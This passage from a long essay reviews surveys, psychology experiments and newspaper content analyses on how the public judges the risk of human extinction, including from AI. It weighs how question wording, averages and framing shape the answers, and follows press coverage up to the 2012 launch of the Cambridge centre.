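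Javorsky's comparison of the American answers with an expert estimate of about 1 in 10 had a similar problem, because that estimate covered a whole century and included events that would kill only a tenth of humanity.

### Why the answers conflict

One reason is that people were judging different events. Respondents to the 2013 survey rated both the end of their way of life and the end of humanity, using the same scale and time span, and were more than twice as likely to choose 5 or higher for the first. "Our existing way of life" could end in a nuclear war, but it could also end because people stop using oil or start living with robots. Someone born in 1913 might reasonably have said in 2013 that their childhood way of life had ended. The 54% is therefore poor evidence that most people expected civilisation to collapse.

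The time span made an even bigger difference. When Greenberg asked about extinction without giving a time span, the median answer in one survey was 75%, which is sensible because humanity will presumably die out eventually. In May 2017 another American survey, *Climate Change in the American Mind*, asked about extinction caused by climate change, also without a time span, and the median was about 1 in 3. Greenberg got a similar figure with the same question, but when he added "in the next 50 years", the median fell to 1%.

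| Event | Time span | Survey | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The existing way of life ends | 100 years | Randle and Eckersley | mean 47% |
| Humans are wiped out | 100 years | Randle and Eckersley | mean 25% |
| Humans become extinct | 50 years | Greenberg | medians from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 |
| Humans become extinct | none | Greenberg | median 75% |
| Climate change makes humans extinct | none | *Climate Change in the American Mind* | median about 1 in 3 |
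| Climate change makes humans extinct | 50 years | Greenberg | median 1% |

The answer scales also differed. On Randle and Eckersley's scale, the lowest answer was "no chance, almost no chance", labelled 1 in 100, and the next was 1 in 10. Anyone who thought the chance was 1 in 10 million had to choose the same answer as someone who thought it was 1 in 200. People rarely volunteer a number such as 0.00001% unless the researcher offers it. But offering it may suggest that it is a reasonable answer, so neither kind of scale can be assumed to measure what people really believed.

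Finally, Randle and Eckersley reported means and Greenberg reported medians. Suppose 100 people are asked about the chance of human extinction in the next century, and 40 answer 1 in 10 million, 20 answer 1 in 1,000, 20 answer 10% and 20 answer 50%. The median is 1 in 1,000 and the mean is 12%. Using accurate figures from the same survey, one newspaper could report that the public sees almost no danger and another that one person in five thinks extinction is as likely as not.

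The real samples differed in country, age and education, so this can't explain everything. Still, the most plausible reading is that many people thought extinction was practically impossible, while a sizeable minority thought it quite likely. Anyone designing a campaign only to alert a complacent public would have misjudged that minority.

### Which threats people put first

Larger surveys asked people to compare dangers. The Global Challenges Foundation commissioned the polling firm ComRes to study views of global risks and "the type of response needed" (Global Challenges Foundation, *Attitudes to Global Risk and Governance Models*, 2017). ComRes interviewed 8,101 people aged 18 to 64 online in Australia, Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States between 27 April and 10 May 2017.

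ComRes' *Global Risks Survey* (2017) introduced seven threats as things that "have been identified as global catastrophic risks", with the potential to affect at least a tenth of the world's population. It asked whether people agreed that each "could be considered" such a risk, and then had them rank all seven by how urgently they needed a response:

| Threat | Agreed | Strongly agreed | Ranked it in the top three |
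|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | 83% | 50% | 62% |
| Political violence escalating into war | 86% | 46% | 57% |
| Climate change | 84% | 48% | 56% |
| Other environmental damage | 86% | 44% | 40% |
| Natural epidemics and pandemics | 77% | 30% | 37% |
| Population growth | 80% | 35% | 32% |
| Artificial intelligence | 53% | 18% | 16% |

The first column is weak evidence of alarm, because the introduction practically gave people the right answer and "affect" is a much weaker word than "kill". The ranking is more informative because people could not put everything first. Nearly half (47%) put AI last, even though the question described a machine with superhuman knowledge that might threaten humanity. But everyone had to choose a top three, so the ranking can't show whether people thought any of the threats were urgent compared with concerns such as hospitals or wages.

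The sample was also unusual. ComRes weighted it by age, sex and region but not by education, and just over half of the respondents were in the highest education group. Three-quarters called themselves global citizens. Because the survey was online, it probably reached almost none of the poorest people in India or Brazil.

In April 2018 the foundation repeated the survey with 10,030 people and added Russia and Sweden. The polling company's page on the results (Savanta 2018) lists political violence as the most common concern, at 88%, and attributes the rise mostly to European countries "like Russia (93%) and Germany (90%)". But the 2017 survey had not included Russia, so the two surveys could not measure a rise there. If the original eight countries had stayed at 86% and both new countries had answered as Russia did, the average would have risen to about 87% without anyone changing their mind.

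Campaigners and sympathetic news sites drew different lessons from the same survey. Democracy Without Borders' *Survey on global governance finds continued support for supranational decision-making* emphasised that seven in ten people wanted a new organisation with the power to make enforceable global decisions. Population Matters, in *Global risks*, expressed concern that fewer people were worried about population. *Global Survey Reveals Six in Ten People Think World More Dangerous Place* (2018), from the progressive news site Common Dreams, linked the danger to Donald Trump's taking power. But respondents were comparing the world with two years earlier, and Trump had been president for only about 15 months of that period. In 2017, when he had barely taken office, 61% already said that the world had become less secure, compared with 59% in 2018.

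Support for a new global body was probably weaker than it appeared. In 2017, 71% of respondents wanted one, but 54% thought the existing international system could deal with global risks, so at least a quarter must have held both opinions. They may have wanted to improve on a system they thought already worked, or they may have agreed with whatever the interviewer proposed.

### AI and ordinary worries

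Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared AI with a wider range of dangers. YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults for them between 6 and 14 June 2018. Each person was given five global risks from a list of 15 that included a worldwide recession, food crises and terrorism, and judged how likely each was within ten years and how much harm it would do. Zhang and Dafoe defined a global risk as something that could have a "significant negative impact" on at least a tenth of the world's population.

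Respondents rated natural disasters, cyberattacks and extreme weather as both likely and harmful. They put harm from AI and from synthetic biology near the bottom on both measures. Zhang and Dafoe warned against taking the average likelihoods literally, because the middle option was a 40–60% chance and people who are unsure tend to choose something near the middle. Taken literally, and assuming the risks are independent, the averages would mean that about eight of the 15 disasters would happen within ten years.

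At least one of the estimates looks less foolish now that COVID-19 has occurred, less than two years after the survey. About 35% of respondents who judged the uncontrolled spread of infectious disease gave it at least a 60% chance of happening within ten years.

Zhang and Dafoe found much more fear of AI when they asked about the long run. They asked people to suppose that machines could one day do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human, and to rate the overall effect on humanity. Twelve per cent chose "extremely bad", an answer that mentioned possible human extinction. Another 22% expected the effect to be bad on balance, 26% good or extremely good, and 18% didn't know. The 12% is a share of respondents, so it can't be compared directly with the average probability of 9% that AI researchers gave for a similar outcome.

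None of these surveys measured whether people thought preventing extinction should come before ordinary concerns. Randle and Eckersley's list of 23 public worries included crime, corruption and online bullying, but not human extinction itself. Zhang and Dafoe came closest when, in another question, they asked people which AI problems governments and companies should manage carefully. People were most concerned about privacy, surveillance, cyberattacks and fake content online. They rated a failure of critical AI systems that could kill at least a tenth of humanity as less important than machines acting against their users' values, for example by physically harming people.

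Zhang and Dafoe suggested that respondents gave lower ratings to problems that seemed unlikely. That would be reasonable if respondents thought the catastrophe was thousands or millions of times less likely than the smaller harm, but on average they rated its probability only about five percentage points lower. It is more likely that they were rating how relevant each problem felt, without multiplying its probability by its severity.

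### After COVID-19

The pandemic changed what people said they feared, but the surveys do not measure the change well. In spring 2018, Pew Research Center (2019) asked people in 26 countries about eight international threats to their own country. Climate change ranked first in 13 countries, and ISIS or cyberattacks ranked first in others. Infectious disease was not on the list. In 2020, Pew asked a similar question in 14 advanced economies and included infectious disease, which ranked first in the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea.

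Pew's results on climate change can be compared for countries surveyed in both years, but it has no comparable earlier figure for disease. In 2017 only 37% of ComRes' respondents put epidemics among their three most urgent threats, which suggests that concern later rose. However, ComRes surveyed different countries and asked about threats to the whole world, while Pew asked about threats to the respondent's own country. Pew's question also covered threats far less severe than human extinction.

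*British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (Rethink Priorities, 2024) asked 1,452 British adults, recruited online between 31 July and 2 August 2024, to name the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. Respondents had no list to choose from, so their answers show which dangers came to mind. But a person who thinks extinction almost impossible can still name three possible causes, so the survey can't show whether Britons had become more worried since 2013, when 19% gave extinction at least an even chance.

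None of these later surveys repeated Randle and Eckersley's question about extinction or Greenberg's word for word, which would have allowed the most useful comparison up to 2026. Only the foundation's 2017 and 2018 surveys closely repeated each other, and they reliably show change only in the eight original countries. The 2018 answers about AI are the most likely to be out of date, because they predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

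### Opinions formed on the spot

Only 5% of people in the 2017 international survey said they didn't know whether AI could be a global catastrophic risk. Zhang and Dafoe cite another poll from that year in which nearly half of Americans said they were unfamiliar with AI. The two polls covered different populations, but many people probably formed an opinion about superhuman machines only when they read the question. Such opinions may be sincere but still depend heavily on the question's wording.

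Some respondents also pay little attention. When Zhang and Dafoe asked which technologies use robotics, only 68% of people selected industrial robots. So when a survey finds that a few per cent of people hold an extreme view, some of them may have clicked at random.

Open questions such as Rethink Priorities' reduce the first problem because people must come up with their own answers, but they miss dangers that people would take seriously if reminded of them. Rethink Priorities noted that the better method depends on whether researchers want to know what people already have in mind or how they react to a particular threat.

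Linking opinions to action is even harder. The University of British Columbia's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* describes a later study, which found that people who thought the end was near and that humans were causing it supported more extreme action against global threats. People who thought divine forces controlled the end were less inclined to support such action. This fits the 2013 results, in which fear of extinction alone made no difference to support for activism. Support for action may depend more on what people think they can do about the danger than on how likely they think it is.

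People can support action in a questionnaire without doing anything about it. Zhang and Dafoe had some respondents read a short article that quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of everyone instead of destroying civilisation. The article had no detectable effect on whether they wanted the United States to invest more in military AI or to cooperate with China. Even if their answers had changed, that would not have shown that they would vote, donate or write to politicians differently.

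## Psychological theory and experiments on how people judge extreme risks

Experiments can help explain opinions that surveys only record, because an experimenter can change one part of a question for a randomly chosen group and see whether the answers change. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) reviewed the psychology of extreme risks and called for an experimental literature on existential risk, which did not yet exist. He relied instead on experiments about floods, birds and insurance, and argued that people would make the same mistakes about the end of humanity.

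These are some of the obstacles he proposed, with the experiments behind them:

| Proposed obstacle | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Availability: people judge a danger by how easily they can recall examples | estimating deaths from various causes | people thought accidents killed as many as disease, which kills about 16 times more |
| Conjunction fallacy: a detailed story seems likelier than a vague one | ranking statements about Linda, a former student activist | 89% of 88 students thought "feminist bank teller" likelier than "bank teller" |
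| Anchoring: an irrelevant number affects a guess | spinning a wheel, then guessing what percentage of African countries were in the UN | median guess of 25% after the wheel showed 15, and 45% after it showed 65 |
| Scope neglect: concern barely grows with the size of the harm | offering money to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds | average offers of $80, $78 and $88 |
| Overconfidence | giving ranges that are 98% certain to contain the right answer | 43% of the right answers fell outside the ranges |
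| Bystander effect: people in a group wait for others to act | sitting in a room that fills with smoke | people alone reported it 75% of the time, groups of three 38% |

Some of these errors can also lead people to overestimate danger. An overconfident person, for example, can be too sure that humanity is doomed. Yudkowsky also warned readers against using a list of biases to dismiss their opponents, because someone who knows enough biases can find one behind any unwelcome argument.

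Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, proposed a theory of why societies neglect rare catastrophes. The title refers to the "tragedy of the commons", in which people ruin a shared resource, such as a fishery, because each of them gains by taking more. Societies can learn from experience to prevent that, but Wiener argued that they neglect rare "uncommons" risks because they cannot learn about them this way. He gave three causes of this neglect: people overlook dangers they have never experienced ("unavailability"), very large numbers of deaths numb them, and the law fails to deter anyone from causing a disaster that would also destroy the courts ("underdeterrence").

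### Dangers without a precedent

Yudkowsky's best evidence for unavailability came from research on floods. People often refuse flood insurance even when governments subsidise it heavily, and managers on flood plains seemed to treat the worst recent flood as the worst possible one. Dams prevent the frequent small floods, so people take fewer precautions, and the rare large floods can then do so much damage that average yearly damage rises. If people judge the risk of human extinction in the same way, they will underestimate it, since human extinction has never happened.

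Wiener drew a more specific prediction from this, that experts would worry more than the public about rare catastrophes, even though the public usually worries more than experts about dangers it has experienced. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) provides one of the closest tests. The median estimate of the chance of extinction within a century was 5% in two American samples and 15% in a Chinese sample. The median specialist in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave 6%, so the American participants were about as worried as the specialists.

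That result counts against Wiener's prediction but perhaps not against unavailability, because a questionnaire about extinction brings the danger to mind. People might answer 5% when asked and not think of the subject again for years. Coleman and colleagues also caution that the answers may depend heavily on wording. In an earlier study they cite, only 3.1% of participants expected humanity to die out within 100 years.

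Underdeterrence is more a matter of incentives than psychology. Suppose a company worth $1 billion does something that could cause $100 billion of damage. It can't lose more than it owns, so it has little financial reason to care about the other $99 billion. Lipsitch (2016) argued that institutions, individuals and governments can all have rational incentives to treat unpredictable risks as less likely than they are, and suggested remedies such as compulsory liability insurance. Insurance might work for a laboratory accident that kills thousands, but it can't work for extinction because nobody would be left to make or pay a claim. Better public communication would not change these incentives unless it led voters to demand different laws.

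### Good stories

Bostrom thought that films and novels encourage good-story bias, the preference for scenarios with an exciting plot. Stories need characters who struggle against a threat, so a disaster that kills everyone without warning makes a poor plot. Yudkowsky described a related mistake, in which journalists writing about AI cite the *Terminator* films as though their events had happened and might happen again.

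Experiments on the conjunction fallacy test part of this idea. In the early 1980s, one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then break off relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, although a break following an invasion cannot be more likely than a break for any reason. In another study, business students about to visit Bangkok offered less for terrorism insurance the more it covered. They offered an average of $17.19 for cover on the flight home, $13.90 for both flights and $7.44 for the whole trip.

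People also tend to make the opposite mistake with separate dangers, underestimating the chance that at least one will happen. If seven independent disasters each have a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9^7, or 52%. Extinction has many possible causes, so a writer who describes one vividly could lead readers to overestimate its probability and still underestimate the total risk.

The conjunction fallacy is among the better-tested results in this area. According to Yudkowsky, it persisted in every experiment psychologists designed to explain it away, including one in which students bet real money on dice. But forecasting a diplomatic crisis is very different from watching a film, and these experiments do not show how much *Terminator* has affected anyone's beliefs about AI.

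### When more deaths stop mattering

The bird study is the best-known demonstration of scope neglect, but researchers have found something similar with human lives. The amount people would pay to remove a contaminant from drinking water rose only fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23, when the number of deaths they were told it caused each year rose about 600-fold, from 0.004 to 2.43 per 1,000 people. Another study found that changing the number of lives saved by a factor of ten had no effect.

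The usual explanation is that people respond to a mental picture of one victim, such as an exhausted bird covered in oil, and add very little for the number of victims. Household budgets must also explain some of the result, since many families could not afford six hundred times $3.78, or about $2,270. Nobody should therefore expect payments to rise in exact proportion, but a fourfold rise still looks small.

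If numbing works the same way at the largest scale, a disaster that kills 100 million people will seem only slightly worse than one that kills 10 million. Yudkowsky also observed, in what he admitted was only an anecdote, that people who would be horrified by a plan to destroy Paris could discuss the end of humanity calmly, as if it belonged to myth or fiction. Unlike other disasters, extinction would also end the human future. Testing whether people care about that loss requires an experiment that separates it from the number of deaths.

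### Four-fifths of humanity, or everyone

In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the bigger difference between peace and the 99% war, since that difference accounts for nearly all the deaths. But he thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because killing the last 1% would end human history. In *Psychology of existential risk*, a talk to effective altruists, Schubert (2018) pointed out that Parfit's expectation about other people is a psychological hypothesis that researchers can test.

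In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) studied how members of the public in Britain and the United States and students at Oxford judge human extinction. They first asked 183 Americans whether extinction would be bad, and 78% said yes. The participants also felt strongly that humanity should prevent it, averaging 6 on a seven-point scale.

For the main experiments, the researchers changed Parfit's war to an unspecified "catastrophe" and his 99% to 80%, which made recovery more believable. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked those participants whether the difference in badness was greater between no deaths and 80% or between 80% and 100%. With 8 billion people alive, the first difference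 is 6.4 billion deaths and the second is 1.6 billion. The researchers counted people who chose the second as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

They randomly assigned 1,251 British adults to one of five versions of the question, then repeated the experiment with 855 Americans. A further 196 Oxford students saw only the plainest version and the most optimistic one. The percentages are the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who gave the expected ranking:

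| Version | What participants read | Britain | United States | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | only the three outcomes | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Animals | the catastrophe kills zebras, not people | 44% | 35% | not used |
| Sterilisation | people can no longer have children, but nobody dies | 47% | 29% | not used |
| Salience | a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, with a note that humanity could recover from an 80% loss | 50% | 39% | not used |
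| Utopia | unless everyone dies, humanity goes on to a very long future without war, crime or depression | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Parfit was right about most people, at least when they saw nothing but the three outcomes. The other versions moved the answers a long way. Nearly all the differences from the control group were statistically significant; the exception was the sterilisation version in the United States, which narrowly missed the usual threshold. (Two of the test statistics printed for the British sample are too small for the counts beside them. Recalculating them makes the results stronger.)

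The pattern remains when people who gave an unexpected ranking are included. Leaving them out could have distorted the comparison, because among the students only 66% of the control group gave the expected ranking, against 85% of the utopia group. When all students are counted, the share who found extinction uniquely bad rises from 24% in the control group to 65% in the utopia group. In Britain, the share is 19% in the control group, 39% with the reminder and 67% with utopia.

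The researchers also recruited 71 people who considered existential risk the most important cause, mostly through effective altruist channels. In the control version, 24 of the 28 who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad without being reminded about the future. However, they may have recognised the question, because Parfit's argument is well known among effective altruists.

#### What the reminder changed

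Schubert and colleagues concluded that people focus on the victims of a catastrophe and neglect its long-term consequences. Their best evidence is the salience version, which described the same deaths as the control version, but led about twice as many people to find extinction uniquely bad. The utopia version suggests that the quality of the future matters as well as its existence.

But the reminder also told people that humanity could recover from an 80% loss, while the control version did not say whether the survivors could rebuild. Someone who already cared a great deal about the future might have assumed that they couldn't, and reasonably concluded that most of the damage was done by the time 80% had died. The reminder could therefore change that person's answer without making them pay more attention to the future. It also told participants in bold type what to think about, and some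 may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

The results from the animal and sterilisation versions can also be explained in other ways. Conservation campaigns have taught people to think of zebras as a species to protect, but few are used to thinking of humans that way. And if everyone became sterile, the last generation would grow old with nobody to care for it, so people could find universal sterility uniquely bad purely for the sake of those already alive.

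In a cleaner experiment, researchers would tell every participant that the survivors would recover and then remind only half of them about the long-term future. They could also repeat the question a month later, because someone who changes their answer immediately after reading a paragraph has not necessarily changed their values.

Schubert and colleagues found one hint that the change might survive reflection. People who did better on a short test of resisting obvious but wrong answers were somewhat more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, though this correlation doesn't show that thinking harder would change anyone's mind. The American and student experiments replicated the main result, but the same researchers ran them. Coleman and colleagues' later paper, which shares an author with the original, also found that most people (66% to 70%) think extinction would be bad, but its main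 experiments did not repeat the comparison between 80% and 100%.

### From belief to priority

Coleman and colleagues asked whether people who think extinction is bad and fairly likely also want governments to put its prevention first. Some of the answers suggest that they do. In a sample of 185 Americans, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. The median participant wanted to spend 11% of global income on it and guessed that the world currently spent 2%.

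But when 251 other Americans ranked eight goals, preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Only transport and car crashes ranked lower. As in ComRes' survey of global threats, the ranking is more informative than simple agreement.

The researchers then asked how likely extinction would have to be this century before preventing it deserved top priority. The median answer was 30% among Americans and 40% among Chinese participants. These thresholds seem far too high on expected-value reasoning, and numbing might explain them. To test this, Coleman and colleagues surveyed another 1,000 Americans. Half were first asked how likely a disaster would have to be to become the top priority if it would kill everyone in a city of one million. They then answered the same question about the whole world.

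Someone who counted only deaths would set the threshold for the world about 8,000 times lower than for the city, so a 40% threshold for the city would imply 0.005% for the world. Participants adjusted much less. The median threshold for human extinction was 9.5% among people who had considered the city and 20% among those who had not.

Lowering the threshold did not clearly affect how participants divided limited resources between preventing extinction and five current problems. On a scale from −3 (strongly favour the current problem) to +3 (strongly favour preventing extinction), the average was 0.64 with the city question and 0.54 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

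In another experiment, with 568 Americans, some participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning how to calculate expected value and why an unlikely disaster can deserve priority if the harm is large enough. Of these trainees, 85% got at least two of three practice problems right. Afterwards their priorities were almost identical to the control group's (−0.69 and −0.68), but the training lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%.

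Coleman and colleagues suggest that these priorities may be relatively fixed, but their own results give some reason to doubt this. The control groups in the two experiments, run two months apart, used the same scale and the same five problems, yet averaged +0.54 and −0.68. That gap is about twelve times as large as the effect of the city question. Question order or differences between the samples may explain it, but either way, an average that moves so far can't be very firmly fixed.

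People may also have good reasons for their priorities, such as feeling a stronger duty to those who are suffering now or doubting that anyone knows which policies would help. When Coleman and colleagues gave participants a list of reasons why extinction would be bad, participants rated the loss of human progress and the failure of a duty to future generations among the strongest. So they could see the long-term argument and still put health care first.

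### Percentages, comparisons and pictures

The way a probability is stated can change people's reactions even when the facts stay the same. In one experiment that Yudkowsky describes, people rated their support for new airport safety equipment on a scale from 0 to 20. A measure that would save 150 lives scored 10.4, while one that would save 98% of 150 lives scored 13.6. The second measure saves three fewer people, but 98% sounds close to perfect, whereas it is hard to judge whether 150 is a large number of lives for such equipment to save.

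*The 1-in-X Effect on the Subjective Assessment of Medical Probabilities* (Pighin et al., 2011) found that people judged a medical risk to be greater when it was written as "1 in X" than as an equal ratio with larger numbers, so "1 in 200" should sound worse than "5 in 1,000". Ord's "1 in 6" may therefore have alarmed readers more than an equivalent such as "17 in 100" would have, though an experiment on medical risks can't establish that.

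Pictures can help people take in both halves of a ratio. Garcia-Retamero, Galesic and Gigerenzer (2010), in *Do Icon Arrays Help Reduce Denominator Neglect?*, gave people figures on how well medical treatments worked. Many paid attention to the number of patients who fell ill and ignored the total number of patients. Grids with one symbol for each patient made their judgements more accurate. A grid works well for 1 in 6 or 1 in 100. It would need 10,000 symbols to show Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 for natural risks, and the smallest probabilities in Bostrom's calculations would need more symbols than any page could hold.

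Comparisons with familiar dangers avoid that problem but can introduce new errors, as the car-crash story of 2016 showed. Coleman and colleagues' city question, also a kind of comparison, changed a judgement about numbers but not priorities, so a clear comparison may improve understanding without making people want to act.

In *Fear and Liberty* (2004), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives a reason why these formats may matter little to a frightened audience. Under what he calls "probability neglect", people fix on the worst case and stop asking whether it is likely, which can lead to too much regulation. Wiener's theory predicts that people will neglect rare catastrophes, while Sunstein's predicts that they will overreact to them. Both could be right if the response depends on whether a recent event has made the danger vivid.

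### Admitting uncertainty

Researchers who give a probability of extinction also have to decide how much uncertainty to express. Many communicators fear that the public will stop trusting them if they admit uncertainty. A colour scale such as Turchin and Denkenberger's hides much of it, whereas a range such as "between 1% and 20%" shows it.

Admitting uncertainty seems to damage trust less than feared, at least for ordinary facts. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, by van der Bles and colleagues (2020), reports five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Participants read figures on subjects such as immigration and global warming, with or without a statement that the true value might be different. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly. Most of the fall came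 when the researchers expressed the uncertainty in words rather than as a numerical range.

The five experiments included a replication with a national sample, so the result is fairly secure for statistics of this kind. It is less certain to hold for estimates of extinction risk. A statistician can give a range for the number of migrants because there is a true number that better data would reveal, but a range for the chance of extinction from AI mostly reflects disagreement between people, and readers might reasonably trust it less. However, the experiments on overconfidence suggest that a researcher who gives a single precise figure is probably claiming to know too much.

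### Fear and resignation

Pinker's claim that warnings of doom make people fatalistic is, in principle, easy to test. Psychologists have run many experiments on "fear appeals", messages that describe a danger to change behaviour. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined 248 samples totalling more than 27,000 participants. On average, people who saw a frightening message moved 0.29 standard deviations further towards the recommended attitude or behaviour than comparison groups did, a modest effect. The researchers found no circumstances in which fear had the opposite effect.

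That is good evidence against the general idea that fear paralyses people. But fear appeals worked better when they told people what they could do, and when the action was needed only once, such as getting a vaccination. A smoker who hears about lung cancer can stop smoking and will personally benefit, but hardly anyone can do anything comparable about an engineered pandemic.

In a study by Coleman and colleagues, 92% of participants said humanity could do something to reduce the risk of extinction, even if only slightly. They rated governments' ability to make a meaningful difference at 5.8 on a scale from 1 to 7, and typical citizens' at 3.0. An appeal to vote for a policy or press a government to adopt one would fit those beliefs better than an appeal to personal action.

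The smoke experiments suggest another reason for inaction. Participants who each sat with two actors ignoring the smoke reported it only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thought that people who ask why others aren't doing more about existential risk may be waiting for one another in the same way. If so, showing people that others are already acting might work better than frightening them further. However, smoke in a room is an immediate danger that anyone can report, and the experiments did not test how people respond to the risk of extinction.

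Economists have suggested that resignation could even be rational. In the model from *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), people who recognise a risk of extinction become more impatient, because they have less reason to save for a future that may not arrive. The ordinary risk of death has a weaker effect, because children can enjoy what their parents leave behind, whereas extinction would kill the children too.

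Suppose a safety programme would bring benefits in 30 years. If the risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, there is a 97% chance that somebody will be alive to benefit. If it is 2% a year, the chance is only 55%, so the programme looks less worthwhile when the danger is greater. The argument is weaker for a programme that reduces the risk immediately, because reducing the risk makes every later benefit more likely. The argument also comes from a model of consistent, forward-looking people, and the studies of the birds, the smoke and the Bangkok insurance suggest that real people are often neither.

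### Extinction and AI's present harms

Critics of the AI industry have argued that warnings that AI could destroy humanity distract the public from discrimination, misinformation and other harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third.

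The researchers took real news items about AI and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups would read different content in similar prose. One group saw five headlines, with their opening lines, about existential risks. A second group saw five about immediate harms, and a third saw five about benefits. A control group saw none. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how great the impact would be.

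Compared with seeing no headlines, reading about existential risk changed the average ratings as follows. Positive numbers mean more concern:

| Rating | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 (not significant) |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | +0.36 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |
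| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (not significant) |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three experiments. Even if headlines had no effect, three or four of the 69 tests would probably pass the usual 5% threshold by luck, so they adjusted their results for this. After the adjustment, the headlines still significantly increased how capable AI seemed of causing a catastrophe on the five-point scale, but the increase on a ten-point scale was no longer significant.

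The only sign of distraction was the fall of 0.42 in the rated impact of immediate harms, which just missed significance after adjustment and did not recur in the third experiment. If anything, the first experiment suggested the opposite, since people who had read about extinction also thought AI more capable of causing immediate harm. Perhaps any bad news about AI makes people somewhat warier of AI in general. In the third experiment, participants in every group thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

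These are the most direct results on the subject, and the team repeated its main measures, but ratings can miss one kind of distraction. A participant can rate both sorts of harm 9 out of 10, but newspapers have limited space and legislators have limited time, so attention to one harm can leave less for the other. Reading five headlines once also can't reproduce the effect of months of coverage, during which reporters might write about extinction instead of a biased hiring program. Testing for this kind of distraction would mean counting what newspapers printed and what governments did before and after the warnings became common.

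## News coverage and publicity campaigns: the case record

Nobody appears to have published a content analysis of how newspapers covered existential risk as a single category. In a content analysis, readers or a computer program sort articles by fixed rules and count the results. But researchers have counted coverage of AI, and some recorded how often journalists wrote about losing control of it or about a threat to human existence.

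### What newspapers printed about AI

In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) searched more than 3 million *New York Times* articles from 1986 to mid-2016. They found over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", and paid three people on Mechanical Turk to read each one. The readers rated how optimistic each paragraph was about AI and marked which hopes or concerns from a list appeared in it.

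Coverage of AI rose sharply after 2009, and optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period. But the share of AI articles that expressed fear of losing control grew to more than three times its 1980s level. Between 2010 and 2015, the newspaper's keywords most closely associated with AI included "doomsday", "driverless vehicles" and "e-learning".

The threefold rise started from a very low level, with only 231 mentions of losing control of AI in thirty years of articles. Fast and Horvitz counted a mention even if only one of the three readers marked it. When they checked this rule on military uses of AI, about a fifth of the mentions were wrong. Requiring two votes removed the errors but missed 41% of the real mentions. Readers may have made more mistakes about losing control because it is a vaguer idea.

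For *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019) had three graduate students code 399 articles published in five newspapers between January 2009 and September 2018. Roughly a third of the articles were mainly about business, and 34 were mainly about threats. Slightly more articles mentioned a benefit of AI (53%) than a risk (48%). The most common risks were the technology's shortcomings, lost jobs and threats to privacy.

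The students also scored how specific each article was. Journalists covered misuse, lost jobs and privacy in more detail than any benefit, but were vague about threats to human existence. An American who read about extinction from AI in the 2010s therefore probably saw a passing reference that didn't explain how it might happen. The choice of sources may be one reason, since 65% of the articles cited somebody from a business and only 29% cited a scientist.

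Both studies are mainly about *The New York Times*, which published about two-thirds of the articles from which Chuan and colleagues drew their sample. (Their figures for the five newspapers add up to 2,211, but they give the total as 2,485. The difference of 274 is exactly the number from the *Los Angeles Times*, so they may have counted that newspaper twice.) Opgenhaffen, who studied *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* from 1985 to 2020, also found more optimism than pessimism. Coverage in tabloids and on television may have been more pessimistic.

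None of these counts measures what readers believed. Fast and Horvitz treated the newspaper as a proxy for public opinion, while Chuan and colleagues avoided assuming that coverage changed anyone's mind. Their caution seems justified, since nearly half of respondents in ComRes' 2017 international survey still ranked AI last among seven global threats after several years of growing coverage.

### The launch of the Cambridge centre

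In November 2012 the University of Cambridge announced a proposed Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which would study dangers from biotechnology, nanotechnology, extreme climate change and AI. The BBC reported the news under the headline "Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied", with a picture of the robot from *The Terminator*.

The BBC told readers that, according to the scientists, it would be "dangerous" to dismiss concerns about a robot uprising. *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* (2012), an Associated Press story in the Inquirer, reports Huw Price's remark more fully. He said that nobody knew how serious the risks were or when they might arrive, so "dismissing the concerns is dangerous", and didn't mention an uprising. He was worried about "machines that are not malicious, but machines whose interests don't include us", words the BBC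 also quoted further down.

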